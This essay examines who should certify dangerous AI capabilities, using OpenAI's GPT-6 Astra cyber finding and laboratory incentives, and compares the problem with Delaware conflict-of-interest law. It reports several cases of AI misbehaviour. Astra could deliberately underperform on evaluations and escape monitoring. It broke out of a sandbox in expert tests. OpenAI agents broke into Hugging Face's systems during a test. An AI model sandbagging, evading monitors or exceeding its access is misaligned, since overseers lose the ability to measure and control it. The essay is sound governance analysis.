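# Who should certify dangerous AI capabilities when the certifier profits from finding none

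## How a laboratory decides whether its model is dangerous, and what it gains from a "no"

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an AI model could enable severe harm, for example by giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. Much of this testing happens inside the laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A laboratory tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the laboratory's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The formal conclusion is called a finding. A negative finding means that the laboratory has concluded the model has not crossed the threshold, and the laboratory can carry on as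 before.

The oldest policy for deciding whether a model is dangerous, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first appeared in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models, lists twelve developers that had published similar policies before the latest round of revisions. These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice now call for large developers to have a written framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both, and under it OpenAI still makes its own "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold. The company that built the model therefore designs the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and signs the conclusion, and it loses money if it finds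 the model dangerous.

### One finding, step by step

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because OpenAI reached a positive finding and published a good deal about how it did so.

A laboratory starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to do harm, what harm they might do, and how. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It adds a risk to the list only if the risk is plausible, measurable and severe, if people could not already cause the harm with older tools, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For cyberattacks, one of OpenAI's fears is that a single attacker could use a model to hack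 military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

OpenAI's threshold has two levels. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks, and "Critical" covers abilities that open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

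OpenAI begins with automated tests, for which it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. It can follow these with what it calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built its own version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. Astra did far better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox to run commands on the machine underneath, and in the operating system it chained several flaws to turn an ordinary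 user account into one with full control.

All such scores depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training or repeated tries. A model that refuses dangerous requests will fail a weapons test regardless of what it knows. Under its framework, OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings, with the best available software around it. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may find better methods later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, also reported that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations and escape detection.

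OpenAI says some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. For Astra, this took about three and a half weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September the company announced that Astra met it, and two days later it released the model after judging its new safeguards sufficient.

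### Three decisions inside one finding

A laboratory's finding on whether its model is dangerous rests on three separate decisions: where the threshold lies, what the model can do, and whether the model has crossed the threshold. These decisions call for different kinds of expertise, and the laboratory has discretion in all three.

Setting a threshold requires a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, which no test can settle. Anthropic, for example, would regard AI research as automated if models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way that looked likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and revised the threshold for novel chemical and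 biological weapons in May.

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed flat because other sources of progress were drying up. It wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a flat pace is weak evidence of that. The argument is reasonable, but it also closes off one route to a positive finding, and outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered.

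Measuring what a model can do involves judgment, because the laboratory chooses the tests, how hard to try and when to stop. Anthropic's early policy limited this discretion somewhat by specifying 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer meant to keep models from passing a threshold unnoticed between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with a general duty to match the effort of likely adversaries and to estimate informally what further progress would add. It said that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. Both reasons are probably true, but the change means that two honest teams testing the same model under the same policy could reach different conclusions about what it can do.

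To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, a laboratory has to judge whether the evidence fits the threshold's loose wording. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and in the expert-led tests Astra defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI considered all the evidence together and decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. A laboratory that preferred a negative finding could have reported the same scores accurately and decided that two systems were not "many".

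How a laboratory handles doubt matters just as much. For a model near the threshold, the finding may well depend on whether the laboratory assumes the model has crossed it unless that can be ruled out, or assumes it hasn't until a crossing is proven. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule a crossing out, even with no direct evidence of one. The company adopted this practice "out of an abundance of caution" and could abandon it.

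### Who signs

At Anthropic, the same two people propose changes to the thresholds and usually have the final say on the assessment of whether a model has crossed them. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. The board approves threshold changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can also call for outside review. Internal experts do the testing and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The two officers then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. The board and the trustees ordinarily hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the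 risk anyway.

OpenAI's arrangement has an extra layer of review, though a weak one. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster" under the OpenAI framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. Changes to the framework, including its thresholds, follow the same path from the Safety Advisory Group to leadership.

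In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the framework to cover training as well as release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Critical threshold it applied to Astra in September still came from the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still preparing a framework for its newer training practices. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

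Google DeepMind has explained less clearly who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, calls the main thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broad assessment that ends in an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is under control, before the company can deploy a model broadly. A commentary on the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited. On this evidence, the sign-off stays inside the company, as it does at the other two.

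### What a "yes" costs

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs stronger security and safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text calls for halting further development until the company has specified those safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

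OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most concrete figures. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the workloads it covered (inference means running a model rather than training it). Constantin overstated this by calling it a fifth of the machine, since the percentage applies only to the monitored workloads. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure.

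Only some of this resulted from the finding. Earlier in the summer, during a test, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident prompted the two-week pause and much of the new security work. The finding led more directly to a narrower set of measures. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all internal use of Astra with tools. At release, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use, at what it called "significant compute cost". It initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and warned other customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

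A negative finding spares the laboratory these costs, and people can lean towards one without being dishonest. Where a laboratory pays its staff partly in shares, a late or restricted product reduces the wealth of the testers and of the executives who sign off. Launch dates are a less obvious pressure, because evaluation comes near the end, when customers are waiting and colleagues have announced plans. Staff look for a mistake in the test if the score is alarming, but accept a reassuring score and finish.

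The procedure can reinforce this habit. Under OpenAI's framework, if the automated tests stay below their warning scores, the Safety Advisory Group may take no further action, while ambiguous or worrying results lead to deeper study. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it makes the laboratory more likely to catch a test that overstates a model's ability than one that understates it.

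Competition is the most respectable reason for leaning towards a "no". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe, so it no longer promises to follow its own industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it says so publicly, remains more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. These arguments may be correct, but people at any laboratory can believe that theirs is the careful one, and those who do will come to see each week of delay as a harm to the public. Anthropic evidently thinks money can bias outside reviewers, since it bars those with a financial interest in the company, a test that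 an executive who owns its shares could not pass.

### The conflict in numbers

A small model makes the size of the problem easier to see. The figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose declaring that its model has crossed the threshold costs the laboratory C = $200 million in delay, safeguards and lost sales. If the model has crossed the threshold and the laboratory says it has not, the result is H = $10 billion in harm. The laboratory bears a share s = 10% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest. Let p be the probability, given the available evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold.

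A negative finding then carries an expected harm of pH. For society as a whole, including the laboratory, declaring is worthwhile when pH exceeds C, or when p exceeds C/H, which is 2%. If the laboratory counts only its own gains and losses, it compares C with its share of the expected harm, psH, and gains from declaring only when p exceeds C/(sH), which is 20%.

When p is between 2% and 20%, the laboratory profits from a negative finding but the public is harmed. At p = 10%, for example, the expected harm is $1 billion. The laboratory bears $100 million of that but saves the $200 million, so it comes out $100 million ahead. Everyone else is $900 million worse off in expectation.

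The calculation assumes that the safeguards that follow a declaration prevent all of the harm, that a crossing without them is certain to cause it, that the laboratory is risk-neutral, and that the laboratory's cost is also society's cost. If safeguards prevent only half the harm, both cut-offs double, to 4% and 40%. If some of the lost sales go to a competitor, society does not lose that part, and the public's cut-off falls below 2%. The loss to customers who can no longer use a useful tool raises the cut-off, and with Astra some of those customers were defenders trying to fix the same flaws that attackers look for.

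One result does not depend on the figures for cost and harm. The laboratory's cut-off is always 1/s times the public's, so at a 10% share it is ten times as high. Cheaper safeguards bring both cut-offs down and leave the ratio alone. What changes the ratio is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, because it raises s:

| Laboratory's share of the harm (s) | Public's cut-off | Laboratory's cut-off |
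|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 25% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

The first increases in liability close most of the gap between the laboratory's cut-off and the public's. Raising the laboratory's share of the harm, s, from 10% to 25% removes two thirds of the gap, so even partial liability is useful. But s is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, where it is given in money, starts in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the harm were $200 billion and the laboratory could pay $20 billion before going bankrupt, s could not rise above 10%, whatever a court ordered. The cut-offs would then be 0.1% for the public and 1% for the laboratory.

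The model also takes p as given, but the laboratory's staff produce that estimate, and it depends on which tests they choose and how much effort they put into elicitation. Higher liability gives the company a reason to test harder, but the staff still face a launch date and still own shares. A laboratory that expected to pay for every dollar of harm and intended to declare at 2% would still issue the wrong finding if its staff tested too little or interpreted the results too optimistically, and so estimated 1% when the true figure was 5%.

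## How corporate law treats a decision made by someone with a stake in it

Suppose a company needs an office, and one of its directors offers to sell it a suitable building of his for $10 million. As a director he should want the company to pay as little as possible, but as the owner he gains from a higher price. If the board agrees, an outsider can't easily tell whether the building was worth $10 million or the other directors were doing a colleague a favour.

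A laboratory that decides whether its own model is dangerous has much the same problem, and judges have dealt with the company version for well over a century. The most developed rules come from Delaware, the legal home of a large share of big American companies. Its Court of Chancery, where judges sit without juries, specialises in disputes inside companies, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

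### From a ban to conditions

Nineteenth-century American courts treated a director much like a trustee, who may not trade with the trust he looks after. A contract between a company and its own director was voidable, meaning the company could cancel it even if the price was fair. Judges used this flat rule instead of examining each bargain because they doubted that they could work out afterwards what an honest bargain would have produced, and that the other directors would bargain hard against a colleague.

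The rule was easy to apply, but it blocked good deals along with bad ones. A struggling company may find that nobody except a director will lend it money, and the director's building may be the best one in town. A director who knows that the company can cancel if property prices fall will also ask for a higher price to cover that risk, or sell to someone else. Courts and legislatures gradually moved to allowing these deals on conditions. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute dates from 1967. Under its original version, a deal was not voidable solely because a director had a stake in it if the deal was fair, or if the shareholders or disinterested directors (those with no material personal stake in the outcome) had approved it knowing the facts.

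This protected the contract but not necessarily the director. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that the old section did not deal with fiduciary duties, the duties of care and loyalty that directors owe to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder could still sue the director for breaching them, and judges decided for themselves how closely to examine the deal. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, they often applied their strictest test even where the parties had tried to comply with the statute.

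### When judges leave a decision alone

The standard of review determines how closely a court examines a decision and who has to prove what. For ordinary decisions, Delaware courts use the business judgment rule. The judge presumes that the directors informed themselves properly, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder who sues can overcome that presumption, the judge does not ask whether the decision was good. If the company had bought its office from a stranger for $10 million and the building turned out to be worth $7 million, a shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose before getting to question anyone under oath.

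Courts have decent reasons for this restraint. Judges know less about business than directors do, and they see a decision only after it has gone wrong. Directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would also avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. But these reasons depend on the directors wanting the company to benefit from the decision. A director who is selling his own building to the company gains when the company pays more, so a judge has much less reason to trust his view of the price.

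The presumption no longer applies if the shareholder shows that the directors acted in bad faith, that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, or that a majority of those who decided were interested or lacked independence. A director lacks independence if he has a tie to an interested person strong enough to sway his judgment. A board of seven with one seller on it therefore usually keeps the presumption if he disclosed his stake and the other six decided for themselves. The State of Delaware's *Determining the Likely Standard of Review Applicable to Board Decisions in Delaware* (2014) gives the courts' definition of a disinterested director as one who is not on both sides of the deal and expects no personal financial benefit from it. A benefit that goes to the company or to all shareholders alike does not count, so a director whose shares rise because the company made a profitable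 decision is not legally interested, whatever the size of his gain.

The presumption also no longer applies when a controlling shareholder, someone with enough votes or influence to run the company, is on both sides of a transaction. Most of the law described below comes from such cases, because a controlling shareholder can usually replace the directors who are supposed to bargain with it.

### Entire fairness

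In 1975 the Signal Companies bought 50.5% of another company, UOP, at $21 a share. Signal then chose six of UOP's thirteen directors, five of whom were Signal's own directors or employees. Signal still had cash from selling a subsidiary and could not find a better use for it, so it considered buying the rest of UOP. Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board studied the idea. Quimbee's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc* recounts that they concluded any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal paid $21. At $24, the other shareholders would have received about $17 million more.

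Signal did this through a cash-out merger, in which a majority owner buys out the other shareholders for cash whether or not they want to sell. It never showed the study to UOP's outside directors. UOP did get an outside opinion that the price was fair, but the law review note *Minority Shareholders and Cashout Mergers* reports that the bankers produced it in three days. Most of the minority shareholders who voted supported the merger, but they didn't know about the study either.

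The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Signal in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) and set out the entire fairness test that lawyers still use. The controlling shareholder has to prove both fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing covers who proposed the deal and when, how the parties negotiated, what the directors and shareholders were told, and how they came to approve it. Fair price covers the value of what was exchanged, and the court expanded the evidence allowed to include any valuation method that financial experts generally accept. The judge weighs the two together. Signal failed badly on fair dealing because two people with duties to UOP knew what Signal could afford to pay and kept it from the people who were meant to bargain for UOP.

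The controlling shareholder, which has most of the documents and knows why it chose its price, bears the burden of proof and loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided. Entire fairness also makes lawsuits long. Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann (2026) point out in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* that courts rarely dismiss such a suit at the outset because the standard depends so heavily on the facts. A controlling shareholder may therefore pay to settle even a weak claim.

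The most influential part of the opinion may have been a footnote, in which the court said the result could have been different if UOP had appointed a committee of its outside directors to negotiate with Signal at arm's length. *Skepticism but Not Cynicism*, an article on how one Delaware judge treated such committees, highlights this remark. Companies followed the court's suggestion, and special committees, groups of disinterested directors to whom a board gives its power over a conflicted decision, became routine. The courts then had to decide how much credit to give companies for using them.

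### What a committee or a vote buys

The Delaware Supreme Court gave the first full answer in *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), a case about Alcatel's purchase of a company it already dominated. It held that if either a special committee or a majority of the minority shareholders (those other than the controller) approved a deal, the controlling shareholder could shift the burden of proof to the person suing, who then had to show that the deal was unfair. But the test remained entire fairness, so there could still be a trial about the price. The court did not defer completely because directors and minority shareholders know that the controller will still be there if they refuse, and may retaliate.

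The Court of Chancery observed in *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (2013) that some language in *Lynch* suggested a controller would get no extra legal benefit from using both a committee and a shareholder vote. Since a shareholder vote can block a deal, a well-advised controller who was already using a committee had little reason to add a vote.

MacAndrews & Forbes owned 43.4% of a holding company, M&F Worldwide, and Reed Smith (2014) reports that it offered $24 a share in cash for the rest. It made the deal conditional from the start on approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this combination restored the business judgment rule. Morris James' *Kahn v M&F Worldwide Corp* (2014) lists six conditions: the controller commits to both approvals, the committee is independent,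 it can choose its own advisers and reject the deal for good, it acts with care, the vote is informed, and nobody coerces the voters.

The controller had to promise both protections before any bargaining over price. Otherwise it could have traded them for a lower price, for instance by offering the minority a vote if the committee stopped asking for another dollar a share. The two protections also make up for each other's weaknesses. The committee can negotiate and read confidential documents, but its members may be too friendly with the controller. If they are too timid to refuse a deal, the shareholders, who are too scattered to negotiate but have their own money at stake, can vote it down.

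It remained unclear whether a controller needed both protections in deals other than buyouts. In *In re Match Group* (2024), shareholders challenged Match Group's separation from IAC, its controller. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, they claimed that IAC gained at the minority's expense. IAC had used both a committee and a vote, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it, holding that a controller needs both protections to escape entire fairness in any deal that gives it a benefit the other shareholders don't get, and that every committee member must be independent. One member of Match's committee had close ties to IAC, so the procedure did not earn deference.

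Companies and their lawyers disliked the *Match* decision, and some companies were already leaving Delaware or considering it. On 25 March 2025, less than a year after the decision, Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) names *Match* as one of the rulings that led to the bill.

### Section 144 since March 2025

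The new section of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* creates safe harbors, procedures that protect a conflicted decision from challenge if the company follows them. The old version only stopped a deal from being voidable because of the conflict. Under the new version, a court can't block or undo a qualifying deal for breach of fiduciary duty, or award damages against the directors, officers or controlling shareholder on that ground.

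A deal with a director, such as the sale of the building, can qualify in three ways. The simplest is approval by the disinterested directors, who must know the material facts about the seller's stake and any part he played in arranging the deal, and must act in good faith and without gross negligence. On a board of seven with one seller, four of the other six have to vote yes. The seller may attend the meeting and even vote. If four of the seven own shares in the building, most of the board has a stake, and the decision must go through a committee of at least two directors, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. The text does not bar the four owners from taking part in that determination. The second way is approval by a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders, who must be informed and uncoerced. The third is for a defendant to show in court that the deal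 was fair.

A deal with a controlling shareholder needs approval by a board committee, approval by a vote of the disinterested shareholders, or proof that it is fair. Approval by the ordinary board is not enough. The board must expressly give the committee the power to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and the power to reject it. The committee again needs at least two members whom the board has determined to be disinterested, and a majority of its disinterested members must approve. By making one protection enough, the legislature reversed the core of *Match*. The section's wording also seems to excuse the flaw that disqualified Match's committee. If a member is later found to have had a tie, the approval can still count as long as the board had determined that he was disinterested and a majority of the members who were in fact disinterested voted yes.

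A going-private deal, in which a controller buys out the remaining shareholders and the company typically leaves the stock market, still needs both the committee and the vote, or proof of fairness. Neff, Gerber and colleagues, in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, describe this as keeping the protections of *M&F Worldwide*. The number of approvals is unchanged, but both have become easier to use. A controller no longer has to promise the vote before bargaining starts, because the deal has to be conditional on the vote only by the time it goes to shareholders. Section 144 also requires a majority of the votes cast, while the earlier standard required a majority of all the minority's shares. If minority shareholders own 40 million shares and vote 25 million of them, just over 12.5 million votes are now enough to approve the deal, compared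 with more than 20 million before.

Fewer people now count as controllers, too. Someone without a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board can be a controlling shareholder only if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial power equivalent to majority control. Previously, a court could find control at any level of ownership if the facts supported it.

The change that may matter most in practice is to the test for who counts as disinterested. At a company listed on a stock exchange, the law now presumes that a director is disinterested if he is not a party to the deal and the board has determined that he meets the exchange's independence rules. If the company has a controller, the board must also apply those rules to the director's links with the controller. A shareholder can rebut this "heightened" presumption only with "substantial and particularized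 facts" showing a material interest or relationship. Showing that the interested person put the director on the board is not enough.

Exchange rules mostly concern things that are easy to check, such as recent employment and payments. A long friendship or the hope of a future board seat is harder to detect, and a shareholder has to find specific facts about it early in the case, usually without access to the directors' messages. The same bill narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* notes that judges have yet to settle how the presumption and the new definitions of a material interest and a material relationship will work. Their rulings will therefore have a good deal of influence over how harsh this turns out to be.

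### The challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway*

Clearway Energy, a listed company that owns wind and solar plants, regularly buys assets from its majority shareholder, Clearway Energy Group. In April 2024 it completed one such deal for $107 million. Shareholders did not vote on the deal. It was approved by a committee of directors whom the board had found independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder, sued on 6 May 2025, six weeks after the new law took effect. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid for an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho (Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*).

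Under the law when the deal closed, a committee's approval alone would at best have shifted the burden of proof. But the legislature applied the new section to earlier deals unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025, the day the bill was introduced. Rutledge sued after that date, so he challenged the law itself.

Rutledge made two arguments, which the law firm Cooley sets out in detail. The first was that Delaware's constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery its traditional powers, and that a court which can neither award damages nor block a deal has lost them. The second was that the legislature had taken away a claim that already belonged to him. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both on 27 February 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these cases and that the legislature had only changed the standard of review and the available remedies,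 as it had done before. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) mentions two earlier provisions that the court relied on as precedents. One lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness. The other lets an owner of 90% of a company absorb it, leaving minority shareholders only the right to have a court value their shares. On the second argument, the court found it "highly questionable" that Rutledge had lost any property right, and held that the law was a reasonable use of the legislature's power in any case.

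The Delaware Supreme Court decided that the state's legislature may do this. It did not decide whether doing so was wise, whether Clearway paid too much, or whether Clearway's committee met the conditions. WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) stresses that the Court of Chancery still decides that last question in each case.

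Critics say that the amendments let controllers enrich themselves at minority shareholders' expense, and Redburn and colleagues add that investors who fear this may put less money into controlled companies. Hodges (2026), in *DExit Averted*, expects fewer claims to survive and lawyers to shift from arguing about price to arguing about directors' social and business ties. The legislature also has some reason to go easy on managers and controllers, because Delaware earns substantial fees from the companies registered there, and managers and controllers have far more say than small shareholders in where a company registers.

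The defenders' best reply concerns ordinary business purchases. Jonathan Bond, a lawyer for Clearway, told AmLaw Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that purchases from the controller, reviewed by independent directors, are at the core of the company's business model. Holding a shareholder vote on each purchase would be slow and expensive, but skipping the vote risked a lawsuit that a judge would rarely dismiss early. Suppose such a suit costs $5 million to defend and has a 10% chance of winning $20 million. The claim's expected value is $2 million, but a defendant who only wants to save money would pay up to $7 million to settle. Shareholders as a group do not obviously gain from such a system.

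I give less weight to the number of law firms that praised the ruling, because most of them advise companies on these deals, while Hodges' firm sues on behalf of shareholders.

Both camps say that once a committee has approved a deal, the judge examines the committee instead of the price.

### One deal under each set of rules

An invented deal, loosely modelled on Clearway's, illustrates the differences. A listed company buys a wind farm for $100 million from its parent, which owns 60 million of the company's 100 million shares. A committee of three directors approves the purchase, and the shareholders do not vote. A minority shareholder then sues on the company's behalf, claiming that the wind farm was worth only $80 million.

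If that is true, the parent received $20 million too much as the seller. It also bore $12 million of the overpayment because it owns 60% of the buyer, so it gained $8 million overall. The minority shareholders, who own the other 40%, lost that $8 million. If the shareholder wins, the parent pays the $20 million back to the company.

Suppose each side in a trial hires an expert. In one possible outcome, the judge finds the experts equally persuasive. In another, the shareholder's expert convinces the judge that $80 million is right. The table varies both the law and the protections, and assumes that any committee or vote was sound.

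| Rule and protection | Who must prove what | Experts equally persuasive | Judge would accept $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule, if the seller were a stranger | Shareholder must overcome the presumption | Dismissed before trial | Dismissed before trial |
| *Weinberger*, no committee or vote | Parent must prove fairness | Parent loses | Parent loses |
| *Lynch* and *Match*, committee only | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Parent wins | Parent loses |
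| *M&F Worldwide* and *Match*, committee and vote promised at the start | Shareholder must overcome the presumption | Dismissed before trial | Dismissed before trial |
| Section 144 since 2025, committee only | Shareholder must show that the committee fell short | Dismissed before trial | Dismissed before trial |

Under the nineteenth-century ban on directors' deals, a director who had sold the wind farm would always have lost, even if the farm had been worth the full $100 million.

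The third and fifth rows show the actual deal, which had a committee and no vote. Before 2025, a shareholder with convincing evidence about the price could recover the $20 million. Now the same evidence is of little use unless it also helps show that the committee was grossly negligent, acted in bad faith or did not know the material facts. A $20 million overpayment might not be enough to show any of these, but a $70 million overpayment would probably raise questions about the committee's conduct.

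Small changes in the facts can reverse the result. If the parent had a secret study valuing the wind farm at $80 million and the committee never saw it, the shareholder could argue that the committee lacked a material fact, so the safe harbor does not apply. If the board let the committee negotiate the deal but kept the power to reject it, the committee's approval would not satisfy the statute, and the parent would need a shareholder vote or proof that the price was fair. If the parent were buying out the minority and taking the company private, the committee's approval would not protect it without a shareholder vote as well.

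### What to ask of a conflicted decision

Delaware's judges and legislators have disagreed for forty years about how much protection is enough, but they keep considering the same few facts about a decision. The first is who has a stake in it. Section 144 defines a material interest to include "the avoidance of a detriment", so avoiding a loss can count as much as making a profit. The definition excludes benefits that all shareholders get. Whether that exception covers most of a laboratory's conflict of interest is a hard question, and it affects how far this body of law can apply to laboratories.

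It also matters who approved the decision, who judged those people to be disinterested, and what they knew. Signal's study shows that an approval means little when the interested side withholds the most important number. Directors can generally rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and on experts chosen with reasonable care, which is sensible because they can't check everything themselves. But a committee that gets all of its information from interested people may approve a bad decision in good faith.

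The people who approve the decision must also have had the power to reject it. Delaware's legislature wrote this power into its statute on deals involving controlling shareholders, even as it relaxed other requirements. A group that can only comment on a decision, or that hears of it afterwards, would not qualify.

The law also has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. In *Weinberger*, the party with the conflict bore the burden of proof, and after *Lynch*, approval by a committee or a shareholder vote could shift that burden to the challenger. OpenAI treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, which put the burden on showing that the model was below the threshold.

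## The case for letting the laboratory decide and publish its reasons

The main candidates for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold are the laboratory, independent directors or trustees, outside evaluators, and a public authority. The laboratory decides today, and many people in the industry think it should continue to do so and publish its reasons. The White House has leaned toward this view. When six companies signed the White House Accord on AI safety in September 2026, President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

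### What the laboratory can do that others can't

The practical argument starts with how the testing works. Much of the material for it comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The paper describes common practice and does not itself argue that laboratories should have the last word.

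The cheapest method compares a new model with an older one that the laboratory has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the laboratory can usually stop there. Otherwise it can check whether the model gets a novice past the known bottlenecks, which are skills that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as practical wet-lab work. If the model can get a novice past all of them, the laboratory can simulate much of the attack by having novices attempt a safe version of the steps, some with the model and some without it, and comparing how often they succeed. The laboratory has the older models' scores and knows what changed in training, so it can quickly work out which models need the expensive tests.

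The laboratory can also elicit more of a model's capabilities than an outsider can. Its staff can train a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, attach better tools and test again the next day. An outsider with ordinary access may mistake a refusal for inability. The laboratory can also test during training, before anyone else has the model. OpenAI needed about three and a half weeks to reach its finding on Astra with full access, and an outsider would first have had to negotiate access and learn how the model behaves.

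Secrecy is another reason to keep the work inside the laboratory. Each additional organisation that holds a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) gives thieves another target. A detailed test for weapons skills could also help someone build the weapon.

Defenders of self-assessment add that the laboratory bears the consequences of its mistakes. It faces lawsuits and may lose customers if it wrongly clears a model, and it loses sales if it is too cautious. An official who blocks a harmless model loses very little, so he may block too many models.

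Most of these arguments support letting the laboratory run the tests more than letting it make the finding. Knowing a model well doesn't settle how much risk the public should bear, and the team best able to elicit a model's capabilities can also stop testing early. The Frontier Model Forum itself recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, to increase objectivity. That probably helps, but both groups still work for the same company and may own shares in it.

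### Disclosure in place of approval

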